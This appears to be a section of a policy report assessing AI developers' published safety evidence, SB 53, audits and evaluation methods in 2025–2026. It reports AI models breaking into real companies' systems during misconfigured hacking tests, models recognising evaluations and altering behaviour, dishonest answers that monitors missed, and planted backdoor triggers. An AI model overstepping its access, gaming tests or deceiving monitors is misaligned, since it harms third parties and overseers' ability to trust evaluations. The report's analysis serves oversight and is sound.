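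## 2025–2026: How good the developers' evidence has been

Outsiders can judge a model's risk from a developer's safety documents only if the documents contain enough information. Several groups of researchers have graded these documents since 2025, and even the highest-scoring companies have received low marks.

### Grading the published evidence

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed each of 100 pieces of information, such as how much computing power they used and which risks they tested for. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89 percent of the time, and companies could then contest the results. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

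Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at launch, and only IBM released what an outsider would need to repeat a risk test. IBM's model was cheap by frontier standards, at about $10 million, so the most thorough evidence is about one of the less worrying models.

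The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the two figures are hard to compare because the researchers introduced 55 new items and kept only nine unchanged.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and concentrates on safety. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and asked seven outside experts to grade the companies on it. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, and four companies failed.

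The overall grades need some discounting. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and the indicators included whether a company had answered the institute's own survey and whether it had endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The institute also had to assume that companies' official statements were true.

Its specific findings are more useful. No company had run a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous, on its flagship model. Almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Only OpenAI explained how its outside testing related to internal use, and it said outsiders finished testing only after staff had been using the model widely for some time.

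### Promises that change

Because SB 53 makes large developers follow their own safety frameworks, its value depends heavily on what those frameworks promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Low scores are understandable in a young field, but a company could score 54 percent by copying the best practices of all its rivals.

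Companies also revise their frameworks, often without making clear what changed. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. Where a company had published an account of its changes, 64 percent of the material changes were missing from it or described too vaguely to identify, including 30 percent that were missing altogether. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were more likely to obscure a weakening (70 percent) than a strengthening (52 percent).

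These figures are less certain than they look because an AI system did the first round of coding, Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the results, and no second person coded them independently. But Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which closely follows the wording of SB 53, clearly shows the basic problem. Anthropic has published a list of changes covering four versions but has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the list.

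SB 53 requires a company to justify changes to its framework but not to list them, and Zhu proposes requiring a list. This would take very little work, since Anthropic already publishes marked-up comparisons for its main framework. Zhu examined one comparison in full and found that it showed all five material changes.

Vague wording can weaken a promise even if nobody revises it, because the developer can decide what the promise means when it releases a model. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group said OpenAI had released such a model without them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said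 it had clarified the meaning in the new model's safety report.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes SB 53 as producing "disclosure of intent" rather than verified compliance. That description is slightly unfair, because large developers must also summarise the results of their risk assessments, although the law does not require anyone to verify the summaries.

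### Has the law improved the evidence?

Nobody has yet separated the effect of the new laws from what companies would have published anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged in February that it was too early to assess the laws in detail. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed Europe's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than the rest, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies rather than because they published better risk tests. Companies that were already more open may also have been more willing to sign.

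SB 53 probably changed little for companies that already published system cards, because those cards could satisfy its reporting duty, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised. When the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence, five months after SB 53 took effect, it found no uplift trials on flagship models and hardly any independent review. SB 53 requires neither, so these gaps do not mean companies broke the law.

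Europe's law requires more, but providers file much of it confidentially. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for models used in government, checks public information against 20 topics on which the European Commission's AI Office can demand information. The benchmark can show that a document isn't public, but not whether the regulator has it.

### Why a test can understate risk

Even an honest, detailed report can make a model look safer than it is if the tester did not try hard enough. Suppose an attacker gets past a model's safeguards in 1 percent of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably conclude that the safeguards work, but someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once.

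Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full abilities, which can include giving it better tools or testing a version that does not refuse requests. The Future of Life Institute's graders credited the three leading companies with structured elicitation, and one grader criticised xAI's as weak. The grades do not show how much danger xAI's tests missed.

A company that does not say how many attempts it counted could truthfully report an "attack success rate" of either 1 percent or 63 percent for the same model. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper in which Chouldechova and colleagues found that differences between rates in published research often come from how researchers measured them rather than how good the attacks were.

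Developers also choose which dangers to test for. The institute's graders noted that Meta had left out manipulation and that xAI had no data on whether its models could do AI research. One grader complained that companies did not discuss how they chose which risks to test for. Readers may therefore see reassuring results on several dangers but none on the most important one.

A test score also needs a baseline, such as the internet-only group in the earlier biological-weapons example. Uplift trials include one, so their absence matters. Without a baseline, a score can make a model seem more or less dangerous than it is, but a company can describe almost any result as no worse than existing tools.

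Companies also rarely disclose whether a model's training data included the test questions, and none of the 13 in the transparency index did so adequately. Such overlap makes a model look more capable than it is on tests of ability. It can also make a model look safer than it is on tests of whether it refuses dangerous requests, because the model may refuse the familiar requests but answer new ones.

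The hardest problem is that some models can tell when they are being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues quote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as finding that models now distinguish evaluations from real use and "alter their behaviour accordingly". They also cite experiments in which models gave dishonest answers, and every monitor that judged only the output missed them. Running more of the same tests will not help if the model behaves well each time. The developer has to compare the results with records of real use, which outsiders seldom see.

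### The break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In 2026 Anthropic had the opposite problem when its models treated real computer systems as part of a test. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that Anthropic began searching old test transcripts for break-ins on 23 July. The company announced the first three break-ins on 30 July.

The breaches happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker tries to find a hidden piece of text in a practice system. *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran the exercises with an outside firm, Irregular, and that the models involved were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Someone had misconfigured the test environment, leaving it connected to the internet. One model got into a real organisation's database, another published a malicious software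 package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

In July, Anthropic presented the break-ins mainly as a containment failure. According to *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026), the company contrasted them with OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, in which the models had escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw. On 9 September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that put more blame on its models. The company concluded that they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

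Anthropic also disclosed a fourth break-in, which its AI agents had missed when they searched the first 141,000 transcripts. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more. The earlier miss makes that result only partly reassuring.

| Incident | Who discovered it | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intruder, and OpenAI identified its models | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI later named its models |
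| First three break-ins by Anthropic's models | Anthropic, in its own transcripts | Anthropic announced them on 30 July |
| Fourth break-in by an Anthropic model | Anthropic, after its first search had missed it | Anthropic announced it on 9 September |
| Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in a British government test | The UK AI Security Institute | The institute reported them on 4 August |

The British case differed because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September.

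Reporting duties did not uncover any of the incidents in the table. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic did tell the European Commission about their incidents before the public knew, which gave officials some warning. A tighter deadline, such as the 72-hour limit that ZwillGen notes in the vetoed SB 1047, would not have exposed Anthropic's break-ins sooner, because the company had not yet looked for them.

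A duty to search test records regularly would have been more useful. Anthropic took only a week to search 141,000 transcripts and announce what it had found, so a company of its size could manage regular searches. A monthly search could have caught the earliest break-in by May instead of July. The law would need to require some check on the search, such as planting a few known incidents in the records and counting how many are found.

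### Outside audits and deeper access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of safety and security at the leading AI companies. Its co-authors come from more than two dozen organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, and UL Solutions, which certifies products. They know the work well, but some of their employers could gain business from an audit requirement.

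An audit is much more useful if it states a level of assurance, meaning how confident readers can be in the auditor's conclusion. Financial auditors already distinguish a limited review, in which they say only that they saw nothing to suggest a serious error, from a full audit, in which they gather enough evidence to give a positive opinion. An AI auditor who spent a week reading documents should not be allowed to issue the same certificate as one who interviewed staff, searched the logs and attacked the safeguards.

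The level of access largely determines how much assurance an auditor can give. With "black-box" access, an auditor can only send a model requests and read its answers. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite earlier work in which Casper and others argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Deeper access can include the model's internal workings, a version without safeguards, and records of how the company trained and used the model.

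Anthropic's agreement with METR over the break-ins is a good example of deeper access. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents, so it can look for cases Anthropic missed, and employees may give it confidential information. But Anthropic chose the investigator, and the agreement runs for eight weeks unless both sides extend it. The evidence that such access works is promising but limited, because it consists mostly of individual successes rather than comparisons of audited and unaudited companies. In one such success, METR's David Rein found weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring during three weeks of attacking it.

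The main objections to outside audits are cost, delay and the risk that a model's weights will be stolen. Every outsider with access to the weights is another person a spy could target, though auditors can do much of the work on the company's premises. Qualified auditors are also scarce. Payment is another problem. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had offered to pay outside testers, and the White House Accord does little to solve this because it lets each company choose its own auditor.

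An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its framework may also miss the most important problem. A company that has removed a promise to run a test can pass the audit without running the test. Auditors should therefore compare the current framework with earlier versions and judge whether the current one is adequate.

### Making safety claims repeatable

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to set a minimum standard for papers claiming that a frontier model is safe enough to release. Authors would list each safety claim and the evidence a reader would need to check it. They would normally publish that evidence, including the test questions, scoring rules and exact model version. If publication would be dangerous, approved reviewers would examine it in confidence. If that was also impossible, the authors could describe their results but not use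 them to claim that the model was below a danger threshold.

That last rule is the best part of the proposal, because it discourages secrecy without forcing anyone to publish a weapons recipe. It works rather like a penalty default, since a company that keeps its evidence secret loses the right to make a strong claim.

But a conference can control only the papers it accepts, and companies publish most of their safety claims in system cards on their own websites. The rule would affect releases only if a regulator adopted it. Confidential review would also need trusted experts, secure premises and time, and a company might replace the model before the reviewers finished.

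IBM's score in the transparency index shows that a company can publish a repeatable risk test, though IBM risked less by doing so because anyone can already download its model. Among frontier models, Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies ran their own evaluations. But Anthropic redacted key sections, and outsiders still could not repeat the main safety tests.

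Outsiders need permission to change a test as well as rerun it. If a test gives the model poor tools, an outsider who repeats it exactly will get the same misleadingly low score.

### Small public copies

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that any company releasing a frontier model should also release a small "analog" of it, with 0.5 to 5 percent as many parameters. The company would train the analog on the same data, partly by having it imitate the large model, and publish it one to three months after the original. Anyone could then look inside the analog for safety problems and develop fixes that the company could apply to the large model.

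The best evidence for the idea comes from experiments with steering vectors, which are patterns that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden trigger that made models misbehave. They found a vector that suppressed the misbehaviour in a model with half a billion parameters, then adapted it to models three and six times as large. The trigger worked almost every time without the vector and less than 5 percent of the time with it. Another team transferred vectors from models with one and three billion parameters to one with eight billion.

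The largest of those jumps in size was eightfold, whereas under the proposal a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. The experiments also tested whether a fix transfers from a small model to a large one, not whether tests on a small model show what a large one can do. If only the large model is capable enough to help design a weapon, tests on the analog will miss the danger. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour may appear only at large scale.

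They estimate that an analog with eight billion parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1 percent of the cost of training a frontier model. This estimate is probably too low. They note that scaling research suggests training cost rises in proportion to model size if the data stay the same, as they propose. By that rule, the analog would cost 0.5 to 5 percent as much as the large model, which is 5 to 50 times their estimate. They answer that the company can reuse its data and training systems, but nearly all of their estimate is for computing time, which the small model would still need.

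A frontier developer could still afford the higher cost. The risks of misuse and of exposing trade secrets are more serious objections, because the analog might reveal something about the training data and the company could not recall it once people had downloaded it. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest security checks and a delay before release. All four work at the AI company Martian, and one of them led the hidden-trigger experiment, so independent researchers should test much larger jumps before any legislature requires analogs. The proposal would also not cover models that a company never releases, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

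### Putting immature tests into law

One objection to all these remedies is that the science is not mature enough for legislation. If a law names a benchmark, companies will train their models to pass it, and those that pass can tell customers and courts that their models met the legal standard. They will also spend money on compliance that could have gone into better tests. The law may keep requiring the test after it has stopped being useful, as Congress took 40 years to rewrite its rules on chemical testing. REACH in Europe also shows that companies can satisfy a data requirement with poor dossiers.

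The objection is much weaker against procedural duties, such as testing for listed dangers, describing the method, keeping records and letting outsiders examine them. Casper and colleagues favour these process rules because they produce evidence.

The history of chemicals regulation supports them. EPA learned how badly it predicted harm from repeated doses only because European law had made companies test the same chemicals, even though some of those tests were poor. Anthropic's transcripts were useful in a similar way. The company had run the tests to measure hacking skill, but because it kept the transcripts, it could later search them for break-ins nobody had known to look for.

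Procedural duties still leave companies free to choose easy tests. The records can help improve methods only if they show how many attempts the testers made, what tools and computing time the model had, which version they tested and what baseline they used. Researchers can use these details to work out why a test missed a danger, even after the test is obsolete.

Better records will not settle whether a company should release a model this month. A regulator whose test is immature still has to decide how much weight to give a reassuring result, and can reasonably give it less weight than an alarming one. Completing a dangerous task shows that a model can do it, but a model may fail a task it can do because the tester was careless or because it recognised the test.
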